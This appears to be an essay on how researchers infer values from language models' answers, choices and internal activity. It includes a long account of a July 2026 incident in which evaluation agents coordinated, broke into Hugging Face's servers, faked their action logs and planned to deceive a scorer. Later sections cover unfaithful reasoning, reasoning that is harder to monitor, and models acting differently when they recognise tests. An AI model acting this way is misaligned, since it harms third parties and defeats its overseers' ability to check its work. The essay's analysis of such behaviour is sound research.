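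Even so, this seems too much to require for merely having a value. Rowlands's kindly man never examines his feelings, so by this standard he would have no ethics of his own, but other people's suffering clearly matters to him.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) looks to biology for what a system needs in order to hold values. A living thing must keep repairing and rebuilding itself or it dies, so some things are good for it and others bad. Animals have evolved internal warnings of danger, such as the bitter taste that makes them spit out a poisonous berry. A language model doesn't maintain itself in this way. It produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts, so Heylighen concludes that it has none of its own. He grants that it absorbs human values from what people have written, and thinks the real task is to get it to apply them well.

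But Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and a model could have those with nothing at stake. His argument needs a stronger notion, on which something has to matter *to* the system. An account of how values arose in animals doesn't show that they can't arise in any other way, just as the history of flight in birds doesn't show that a flying machine needs feathers. Heylighen could answer that the risk of dying, besides giving rise to values, is what makes anything matter to an organism. This is plausible for an animal's hunger or fear, but less so for many human values. An astronomer in her last week of life may care a great deal whether a comet returns forty years later on the date she predicted, though its return can't help her survive.

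## Language models: inferring values from answers and choices

Philosophers disagree about what a system must have inside before anything can matter to it, but researchers already measure the "values" of language models from what the models write and choose. These researchers rarely mean the same thing by "value". In one study a value is a theme that comes up in a reply, and in another it is a place in a ranking of possible events. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about a model's values even when they agree about what the model did.

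### Traits as scores

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a model's traits by its behaviour alone. They collect pairs of inputs and responses and compute a score from the whole collection, such as the percentage of questions the model answered truthfully. A trait is a particular score, and a model has it consistently if its scores on repeated samples stay close to that score. A character is a list of such traits.

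Inferring a language model's values from its answers is close to Buss and Craik's counting of acts. In one demonstration, researchers drew 100 yes-or-no questions from a set designed to bring out hostility to LGBTQ people, calculated the percentage of hostile answers, and repeated this 100 times. GPT-4 gave fewer hostile answers than GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and its percentage varied less.

Ward and colleagues want to avoid crediting a trait to a program that answers at random and shows the trait by luck, but their measure gives little protection against this. A program that tosses a coin for each of 100 questions will usually be truthful between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, and with 10,000 questions between 49 and 51 per cent. By the definition, it very consistently has the trait of being truthful half the time, though nobody could predict any one of its answers. *Same Question, Different Answers*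 (2026) found a similar pattern in real models. Rewording questions changed many individual answers but left the models' overall accuracy fairly stable.

Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test of intention. When a user says he is having a heart attack, GPT-4 tells him to call an ambulance. If it would have told him to take aspirin instead had he said an ambulance was already on its way, it counts as having intended that he call one, because it drops the advice once the outcome is certain. The test resembles removing the shopkeeper's commercial advantage to see whether his prices change. But a thermostat also stops heating a room when someone lights a fire there, and few people would say that it intended the room to be warm. The researchers accept that their claims about belief and intention depend on the behavioural definitions they chose.

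### Values expressed in conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied how people use Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies called for judgement and not mainly facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written most of the replies, then listed the values in each conversation. For example, if a user complained that his job didn't suit him and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent).

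The researchers describe a value in three ways that are not equivalent. Their abstract defines values as normative considerations "stated or demonstrated in model responses", which makes the output a criterion by stipulation. If the choir's accounting program admits to a double count, it has demonstrated honesty, and no discovery about its motives could show otherwise. The stipulation is legitimate, and Huang and colleagues say that they judge from observable responses and make no claims about the model's intrinsic properties. But it limits what the percentages can support, since Kant's prudent shopkeeper, who charges fair prices out of self-interest, would also have earned the label "fairness" at every sale.

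Elsewhere they write that a value is a consideration that "guides how a model reasons about or settles upon a response". Guiding is a causal notion, so on this definition the reply is only fallible evidence of a value, because a model might write about transparency when something else determined what it said. Their third wording, a consideration that "appears to influence" a response, falls between the other two. A consideration can appear to influence a reply without doing so, and whether it appears to depends partly on the reader. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 98.8 per cent of the cases they checked, which is good evidence that the labels describe the conversations but not evidence about what guided the model.

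In the study, Claude expressed at least one value in 98.6 per cent of the conversations, and users did in 45.1 per cent. This difference doesn't show that Claude brings up values more readily than people do, because the researchers counted the two differently. For Claude, they included values that its choices implied, but for users they counted only explicitly stated values, to protect privacy.

Using a language model as the judge adds a further difficulty, because different judges can disagree. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that when several models rated how strongly the same texts supported a given value, the ratings ranged from strongly negative to positive, though rankings of the texts were more stable. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports closer agreement between models' ratings of themselves and a judge's ratings. It collected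 14,800 responses from ten models and found an average correlation of 0.874 between the models' self-ratings on a questionnaire about human values and the ratings GPT-4o gave. This suggests that the models' descriptions of themselves fit what they write elsewhere. It would be stronger evidence of a value if the two ratings were not both based on what the models write.

### Training for one value

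Arora, Schluter and colleagues used this kind of labelling in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) to study what happens when developers try to instil a value. They treat values as "behavioural traits expressible through LLM generations" and deny that AI systems have agency or beliefs as humans do. They searched existing collections of paired answers for pairs in which exactly one answer expressed a given value, such as honesty, and trained a model to favour that answer. They did this for 15 values in eight fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

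Inducing a value also changed other behaviour. Models induced to express honesty wrote more about respect and transparency, and those induced to express creativity wrote more about innovation. Given 500 harmful requests, models refused more often than before if they had been induced to express honesty, empathy or legality. Inducing creativity made them refuse less often, and the drop was larger than when deception or violence was induced. Inducing any of the 15 values made models more validating and more likely to express empathy. Models induced to be humorous also claimed more often to have a body.

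Much of the change in refusals and tone may come from an instruction to express the target value rather than from training. The researchers measured these side effects in models that had received both, and in finished assistants the instruction made the models express the value far more often than training did. In the assistant version of OLMo-2, the value appeared in 2.7 per cent of replies at first, 3.9 per cent after training alone, and 53.8 per cent with the instruction alone.

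If trying to make a model respect privacy or the law also makes it more validating, users have another reason not to take its warm language as a sign of concern.

When Arora and colleagues showed people replies labelled as empathetic, people agreed with the label only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for deception. The researchers suggest that people expect empathy from every chatbot and mention it only when a reply shows more than usual. Like Buss and Craik's judgements of dominance, these judgements depend on what is normal in the comparison group.

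### Fitting a utility to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world to a model, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They used 500 such outcomes and 23 models, and swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of position.

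They then looked for a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Because a model may choose differently when asked again, they gave each outcome *x* a bell-shaped range of utilities with a mean μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

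where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Suppose a parrot has a mean of 1.2, a bicycle 0.2 and an umbrella −0.3, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1. The model should choose the parrot over the bicycle with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent, and the bicycle over the umbrella with probability Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent. Fitting means adjusting the means and variances until such predictions come as close as possible to the choices the model made. The test is whether the same numbers predict choices that played no part in the fitting, for instance that it takes the parrot over the umbrella 93 per cent of the time.

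A utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Tossing a coin for each pair would give cycles in 25 per cent of triples, since 2 of the 8 possible results are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", meaning that a model's preferences are coherent enough for a utility function to represent them.

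If a utility function fits a model's choices well, the choices have a consistent order, but that order could come from anything. A utility function could predict every choice, including new ones, made by a program that always picks whichever description comes first in the alphabet. The program's choices would never form a cycle, but it wouldn't care about what the descriptions describe. Stable risk preferences are also weak evidence of values. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) infers them from choices between investments and finds them stable enough to treat models as agents with preferences, but a smoker can reliably choose a cigarette every night without valuing smoking.

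We would have a better reason to take the rankings seriously if they predicted something other than more answers of the same kind. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Tim, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, used a large set of questions in which two values compete to rank about 3,300 values for each model, with the mathematics behind Elo ratings in chess. These rankings predicted the results of new contests between values 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4 per cent for o4-mini, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a small test with 20 pairs of values, they also predicted much of what models did in longer conversations. But models were generally no less likely to refuse a borderline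 request when it appealed to their highest-ranked values.

Results for newer models are similarly mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that, for seven models including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average. Its subtitle nevertheless refers to a "utility-behavior gap". Any such gap matters for attributing values, because a value has to guide choice. If a man ranks clean rivers above new cars in every survey but never does anything for a river, his rankings mainly show how he answers surveys. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoids part of this problem by having twenty models carry out the tasks they choose. All twenty had similar preferences. Among questions, for example, they preferred explaining concepts and troubleshooting. Having to do the task makes the choice less like an opinion, though it is unclear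 whether a model loses anything by doing a task it doesn't want.

The best-known finding in *Utility Engineering* is an estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for how the utility of saving *N* people from a country rises with *N*, then looked for numbers of people from two countries with equal utility. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o comparisons between the same countries with an added option, "No preference", and it chose that option every time. Without that option, it again favoured some countries over others.

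They conclude that such answers are largely products of how researchers ask. That seems right about the exchange rate as a measure of what GPT-4o values, although Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recalculate the rate. The neutral answer isn't obviously better evidence of its values, because developers have good reason to train a model to call all lives equal. If GPT-4o favours the same countries whenever it has to choose, it still has a disposition to favour them, which is worrying in a program that allocates medical supplies. But that disposition may only be a way of breaking ties, like a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two identical tins.

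### More happiness and one alligator

The alphabetical program would fail a test that changed how good an option was without changing its alphabetical position. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test of roughly this kind. They count a model's values as coherent only if its preferences carry over to new cases where the same reason is stronger or weaker. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and made a seven-step "ladder" from each. One runs from a human feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the most intense happiness of that person's life. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, in 16 versions of recent models.

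When the two options came from the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. When an outcome from a ladder is compared with a fixed statement, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose the outcome as it improves. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences met this condition. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1 per cent when it reasoned in writing before answering. GPT-5.4 managed 58.6 per cent with such reasoning and 41.3 per cent without. In an example from the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 chose between human happiness and saving one alligator from death. At two points on the ladder, increasing the happiness made the model less likely to choose it.

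Such a model's preferences may be circular. Suppose it prefers greater happiness to ordinary happiness, ordinary happiness to the alligator's rescue, and the alligator's rescue to greater happiness. A utility function that represented all three choices would have to give greater happiness a higher utility than itself, which is impossible. A cycle therefore shows that no single fixed ranking produced all three choices, but it doesn't show which choice was out of place, or that the model is indifferent to human happiness.

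A model can also fail the test without having a cycle in its preferences. If it chooses A over B in 18 of 20 trials and A+ over B in 17, it fails, although it still clearly prefers both to B. Ajayi and colleagues report that choices were mostly close to unanimous, so many of the reversals may be much larger than this, but the 59.5 per cent figure doesn't separate large reversals from small ones. Each sequence has six steps, and one reversal is enough to fail it. If reversals were independent, a rate of about 8 per cent at each step would produce the reported average (0.92 to the sixth power is about 0.61).

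The test is too lenient in another way. A model that chose the alligator every time would get a perfect score, because its preference for the human would never fall. Opus 4.6 had the highest score but some of the flattest results, and its choices showed a reliable trend on fewer sequences than any other model's did. These flat results may be coherent, since someone could reasonably think that no ten minutes of happiness outweighs a death, but they mean that the score partly measures how often a model's choice stays the same.

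Contrary to the claim in *Utility Engineering*, Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. They also found much less coherence about religion and personal freedom than about living things, and argued that noise alone would have affected all topics equally. That argument is weak. The figure for religion comes from a single ladder and the figure for personal freedom from three. Noise also reverses more choices when the options are closely matched, so there is no reason to expect it to affect all topics equally.

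### The same question in another form

Khan and colleagues also tested how much answers depend on the form of a question. They measured *cultural alignment*, meaning how closely a model's answers match those common in a given culture. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of a phrase, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a second experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the apparent preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on the researchers' measure, while switching between joint and separate ratings changed it by only 0.05.

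These experiments mostly changed the format of the questions. Other researchers have changed the wording and found less instability, at least in newer models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) treats a model's values as the priorities implied by its decisions about patients. The researchers replaced between 20 and 100 per cent of the words in the sentences that carried those values. On average, three leading models changed their decisions in fewer than 9 per cent of cases. They also changed 3 per cent of their decisions when the researchers reran the original cases, so not all of the changes after rewording were necessarily due to the new wording.

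*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses a model's choices to infer how much hotel features are worth to it. Rewording the scenarios had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro and more on GPT-4o. The estimates for Llama 3.3 70B varied so much that some were negative, as if the model would pay to do without a feature.

### Inconsistent people

People also answer the same question differently when it is worded differently. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72 per cent chose the safe programme when it was described as saving 200 people. Only 22 per cent of another group chose it when they were told that 400 people would die under it. Both groups still seem to value human life, but the wording affects what they think that value requires.

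Someone with steady values can still choose inconsistently. Suppose a man has an evening free and can either visit his father or hear his daughter's rehearsal. He cares about both and can't say which matters more, even if the visit includes a good dinner. If forced to choose, he may pick the visit over the rehearsal on Monday and the rehearsal over the visit with dinner on Tuesday, though he would rather visit with dinner than without. His choices form a cycle, but he still loves both his father and his daughter. He has no exact rate for weighing the visit against the rehearsal, and a test that forces him to choose makes it look as if he has one but applies it inconsistently.

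Inconsistent choices show that no single fixed ranking produced them all, and a ranking that changes from day to day is evidence that the value is unstable. Inconsistency is evidence against the value itself mainly when something irrelevant to the value explains the conduct better. If the man visited his father only when the invitation arrived in a blue envelope, people would doubt that he cared about the visits. For the same reason, what a model's answers vary with matters more than how often they vary.

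### From ninety to fifty-five

Suppose a tester prepares 100 conversations in which the choir's accounting program has made a mistake that the user hasn't noticed. In 90 of them, the program discloses the mistake in its next reply. A colleague then rewords the user's last message in every conversation without changing the accounts or the mistake, and the program discloses it in 55. To see how much of the difference could be due to chance, they run the original 100 again, and only four answers change.

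The statement "It disclosed the mistake in 90 of the first 100 conversations" is still true, because the second test can't change what the program did in the first. If those 90 answers were honest, they still are. But the evidence no longer supports the general claim "It discloses 90 per cent of its mistakes". Averaging the two tests to get 72.5 per cent doesn't help much, since that figure depends on the tester using each wording equally often. The totals also don't show exactly how many answers changed. At least 35 did, but it could be as many as 55, if the program disclosed in the second test all ten mistakes it hadn't disclosed in the first.

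The program still seems disposed to disclose mistakes when users write as they did in the first test, but not in response to every kind of message. To find the limits of the disposition, the tester sorts the new messages by whether they are neutral or take for granted that all is well, such as "Lovely, I'll send this to the auditor". The program disclosed the mistake in response to 46 of the 50 neutral messages, but only 9 of the 50 others. It still has a dependable but narrow disposition, much like the narrow traits that Doris allows people to have. If the failures had been spread evenly over both kinds of message, the tester could have said only that the program is unreliable.

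The claim that the program values honesty does worse. The obvious rival claim is that it wants to please users. Suppose a program of either kind would disclose nine mistakes in ten when the user's message is neutral. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the first test gives no evidence of which kind this program is. Now suppose that, with a contented user, a program that values honesty would keep quiet with probability 0.2 and one that wants to please would do so with probability 0.8. One silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which would lower the probability that the program values honesty from 50 to 20 per cent. Multiplying the ratios for all fifty conversations would bring that probability close to zero, unless a single quirk in how the program reads cheerful messages accounts for nearly all the silences.

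Even then, the program might value honesty a little and being liked more. Many people are like that, and their friends say they care about honesty but not enough. Or the program may have missed the mistakes because a cheerful message gave it no cue to recheck the figures, just as a careless bookkeeper can value honesty and still miss errors. The tester could check this by adding "Please go over the total once more before you answer" to the same cheerful messages. If the program recalculates the total correctly and still lets the user send the wrong one to the auditor, carelessness is a much less likely explanation.

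## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: attributing a motive from an agent's records

The person testing the choir's accounting program could reword the cheerful messages and try again. After a real incident, investigators may have to infer a system's motive from only the records of what it did and wrote.

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran many *agents*, copies of a model that each work on a task for hours or days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about one in twenty were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

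### Two accounts of the same attack

The first explanation was that the agents wanted the answers to the test. In late July, Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

A month later, three investigators working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a different conclusion. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

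Each task required an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", data meant to prove it had got in. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and took it to mean that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got its flag without using the specified flaw. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the computed flags.

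Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. That was too much to read in their six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. They found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 in helping other agents. When the copies had to pick one main motive for each agent, they picked the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

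The investigators did not check this sorting closely, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive when it submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Their conclusion is therefore tentative, as the word "seemed" in it indicates.

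OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and it treated the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. OpenAI also described agents tampering with their records to trick the scorer, so the two accounts overlap a good deal. According to both, the agents wanted a passing score, but the accounts differ over what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face to help them get one.

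### Conduct, aim and training

Many statements in the two reports would be true whatever the agents wanted, such as that they uploaded harmful datasets, copied private files and shared stolen passwords. "They attacked Hugging Face" implies a little more, because an agent directs an attack at a target, but it doesn't establish why they attacked.

OpenAI's term "reward hacking" mixes a description of conduct with an explanation of it. OpenAI defines the term as finding an unintended way to earn reward without doing the task as designed. Whether a route is unintended depends on the designers' intentions, so someone could establish that an agent had taken an unintended route without knowing the agent's aims. The statement "They looked to cheat by finding the solutions" goes further, because it is a claim about what the agents were trying to do.

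OpenAI attributes the conduct to both training and impossible tasks. During training, agents had sometimes earned reward by probing parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and the rate of such probing rose in one of the training runs behind the research model. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

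This is good evidence about what led agents to the message board, but it barely helps to choose between the two motives, because an agent with an impossible task and a habit of probing might look for either a stolen solution or a way round the scorer. Even someone who thinks, as Davidson did about the shopkeeper, that a motive is a cause of the action has to distinguish the motive from the training that made it likely.

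"The attack was motivated by" also suggests a single motive, but there were about 700 agents. Some acted on assignments from other agents. One agent with a large remaining budget considered ending its own run so that the others could learn about the scorer, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It hardly stood to improve its own score this way. The statement is best read as a claim about how motives were distributed among the agents, and 60 per cent against 30 is not an overwhelming majority, especially in a sample from a single hour.

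### What would have shown a different motive

The best evidence for METR's conclusion is that the agents could compute the flags more than two days before the attack began, so the attack would have been pointless if they had wanted only the flags. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible, in which case there was no legitimate solution to steal.

This doesn't rule out an interest in solutions. An agent that thought the scorer would read its transcript could have used the record of a successful run as a model for faking one. Some agents may have doubted that their task was impossible. But in the first case the stolen solution would have been a means of deceiving the scorer, which may be why the analysis so often tagged the same agent with both interests.

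The answer-key account would look much better if the agents, once inside Hugging Face, had copied worked solutions, handed them in and stopped. Instead, activity fell after the attack turned up little about the scorer, but a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, for reasons the investigators could not discover. One important coordinator seemed to lose interest when others found no link between Hugging Face and the machines that hosted the tasks. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, though, so it may have run out of budget.

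An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could run the same model on the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, and tell half of the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents submitted their computed flags and left everything else alone, the imagined check had driven the others. If they attacked as often as the others, that would be evidence against METR's account. Researchers could also put worked solutions and the scorer's code behind separate locks, much as Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave rats a choice between a cagemate and chocolate.

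METR's investigators could not do this. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and the investigators had no chance to query it. The scope of their investigation also did not include how training had produced the behaviour. METR had already called for inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

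### What the agents wrote before they acted

Without experiments, the investigators relied heavily on the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. In one respect this is better evidence than a shopkeeper's answer to a customer, because the agents don't seem to have been writing for a reader. At least a fifth of them showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked entries, all of them small and obvious tests as far as the investigators could see. Yet the agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" They also wrote down plans to deceive the scorer, which they would hardly have done if they had been trying to make a good impression.

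That makes it likely that the agents weren't hiding a worse motive behind a better one. It helps less in deciding between two motives that both look bad, since an agent had no obvious reason to admit one and conceal the other.

The agents' actions sometimes matched what they had written. One agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might count as manipulation and asked the message board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan. The first wrote that it would not send the email, and it seems not to have sent it. But many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then attacked it. One of these agents added that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking Hugging Face, and concluded, "We should continue." A consideration can therefore appear in an agent's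 reasoning without being strong enough to change what the agent does.

A consideration can also influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers or a file that appeared to contain the answer key. They looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, so that the hint had probably made the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers then trained models in settings that rewarded picking a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to do so more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five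 of the six settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without planting a cue in the prompts. They asked whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, with a plausible argument each time. A preference for one answer seems to have come before the argument. The rate of these contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

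How much a model relies on its written reasoning also depends on how hard the question is. Boppana and colleagues, in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), trained small programs to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. On easy factual questions, the programs could often do so long before the written reasoning reached the answer. Stopping the model once the answer was clear cut the text by up to 80 per cent on these questions and by about 30 per cent on hard science questions, with similar accuracy. METR had reported something similar in 2025, when it repeated the hint experiments with hints too complicated for the models to use without working them out in writing. The models nearly always disclosed that they were using these hints.

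Breaking into a company's servers is hard and takes many steps that depend on each other, so the July transcripts are probably a good guide to the agents' *plans*. A motive needs much less written reasoning. An agent has to work out how to make a server run its code, but it may prefer one target to another without working anything out, just as the models in the hint experiments didn't have to write "I'll trust the professor". Those experiments are therefore a reason for caution about the 60 per cent figure, even if GPT-5.6 Sol sorted every transcript correctly.

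### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

This kind of evidence may be getting weaker. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reported "a substantial decrease" in how well observers could monitor the model's reasoning compared with earlier models. A passage of the card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* says that when the model misbehaved, its reasoning contained less incriminating information. OpenAI tested this with and without pressure on the model to evade monitoring.

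OpenAI says its finding that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to. OpenAI saw no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and in its evaluations Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning, up from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

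These results weaken innocent-looking reasoning as evidence more than incriminating reasoning. If a model can write whatever reasoning suits it, a model with something to hide is nearly as likely to produce an innocent-looking page as one without, so the page's likelihood ratio is close to 1. A page in which the model plans to deceive a scorer is still strong evidence, because a model trying to look innocent would have left the plan out. The July investigation relied mostly on incriminating pages. An investigator with the same number of transcripts from a model like Astra could find less evidence in them, and would have more trouble treating the lack of a stated motive as evidence that the model didn't have one.

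The cause of the decline is less certain. Forkast links it to a design in which the model passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, which lets it do more work before it writes anything. Several experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were more alarmed by the prospect of other companies copying this design and taking it further than by its effect on Astra.

### Adding "evil" to a model's activity

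If what a model writes can mislead, researchers can try looking inside the model. Runjin Chen and colleagues did this in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

For each trait, they had a model answer the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the answers that showed the trait, did the same for the answers that didn't, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, *v*, is a direction in the model's internal activity. They could then change that activity, *h*, as the model wrote:

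new *h* = *h* + α*v*

Here α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Adding the evil direction made the models give cruel and unethical answers to ordinary questions, and adding the sycophancy direction made them flatter the user. Subtracting a direction reduced the trait in models whose further training had brought it out, though strong subtraction also made them worse at general tasks.

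The researchers also measured how far a model's activity pointed along the direction *v* just before it began to answer, without changing that activity. They used prompts that encouraged the trait to different degrees. The measurement correlated with another model's ratings of how strongly the answers showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.75 and 0.83.

When researchers only measure activity along the direction, that activity is a symptom. When they add to it and keep the prompt the same, the answers become cruel, so the added activity is a cause of the cruel answers. It doesn't follow that the same activity causes cruel answers when nobody interferes, just as enough wine will make most people talkative, but talkative people are not usually drunk. The subtraction experiments are better evidence on this point, because removing the activity reduced a trait that the researchers had not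 produced by adding *v*.

Whether the direction could be the *ground* of "this model is evil" depends on what a trait is. If a trait is a pattern in conduct, as Buss and Craik held, the cruel answers are the ground and the direction helps to explain them. If a trait is an inner state, as Armstrong held, the direction might be that state. But researchers derived the direction from a model that was obeying an instruction to act evil, so it may represent something like "write what a villain would write", which an actor could have in mind without being a villain.

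Conduct is the test here, as pulling was for Wittgenstein's rod. Chen and colleagues found their direction by sorting answers and confirmed it by looking at more answers. If high readings had come before kind answers and low readings before cruel ones, they would have concluded that they had the wrong direction, not that the kind answers were evil.

Even a perfect measurement of this sort would leave much about a model's values uncertain. A direction that makes a model report its errors might represent concern for the user, a rule about errors, or an expectation of approval. To tell these apart, researchers would again have to vary the circumstances and see what else changed with the direction.

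### When the model knows it is a test

All of these tests assume that an agent behaves much as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave differently because it is being observed. Kant's shopkeeper likewise revealed most about his motive when he served a stranger with nobody else in the shop.

Good conduct in a test can lose nearly all its value as evidence of a model's values if the model can recognise tests. Take an invented example in which a model that values honesty would admit a mistake 95 per cent of the time. A model that only wants to pass would admit it 30 per cent of the time when it thinks the situation is real, and 90 per cent when it recognises a test. If neither model can recognise tests, one admission raises an observer's confidence that the model values honesty from 50 to 76 per cent. If the second model recognises half of the tests, it admits the mistake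 60 per cent of the time on average, and the observer's confidence rises to only 61 per cent. If it recognises all of them, confidence rises to only 51 per cent.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into this problem in a joint study with OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models to consult written principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to the task. Over 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models' reasoning treat a scenario as a test, and more common when they made it treat the scenario as real. The researchers therefore could not rule out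 that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

This experiment is also some of the best evidence that written reasoning can affect conduct, because the researchers altered the reasoning and the conduct changed.

The difficulty is greater with later models. In 58 per cent of Apollo's test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be under evaluation, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, according to Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 (2025). When Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to recognising tests, misbehaviour increased in some cases. In Apollo's tests early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned testing so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

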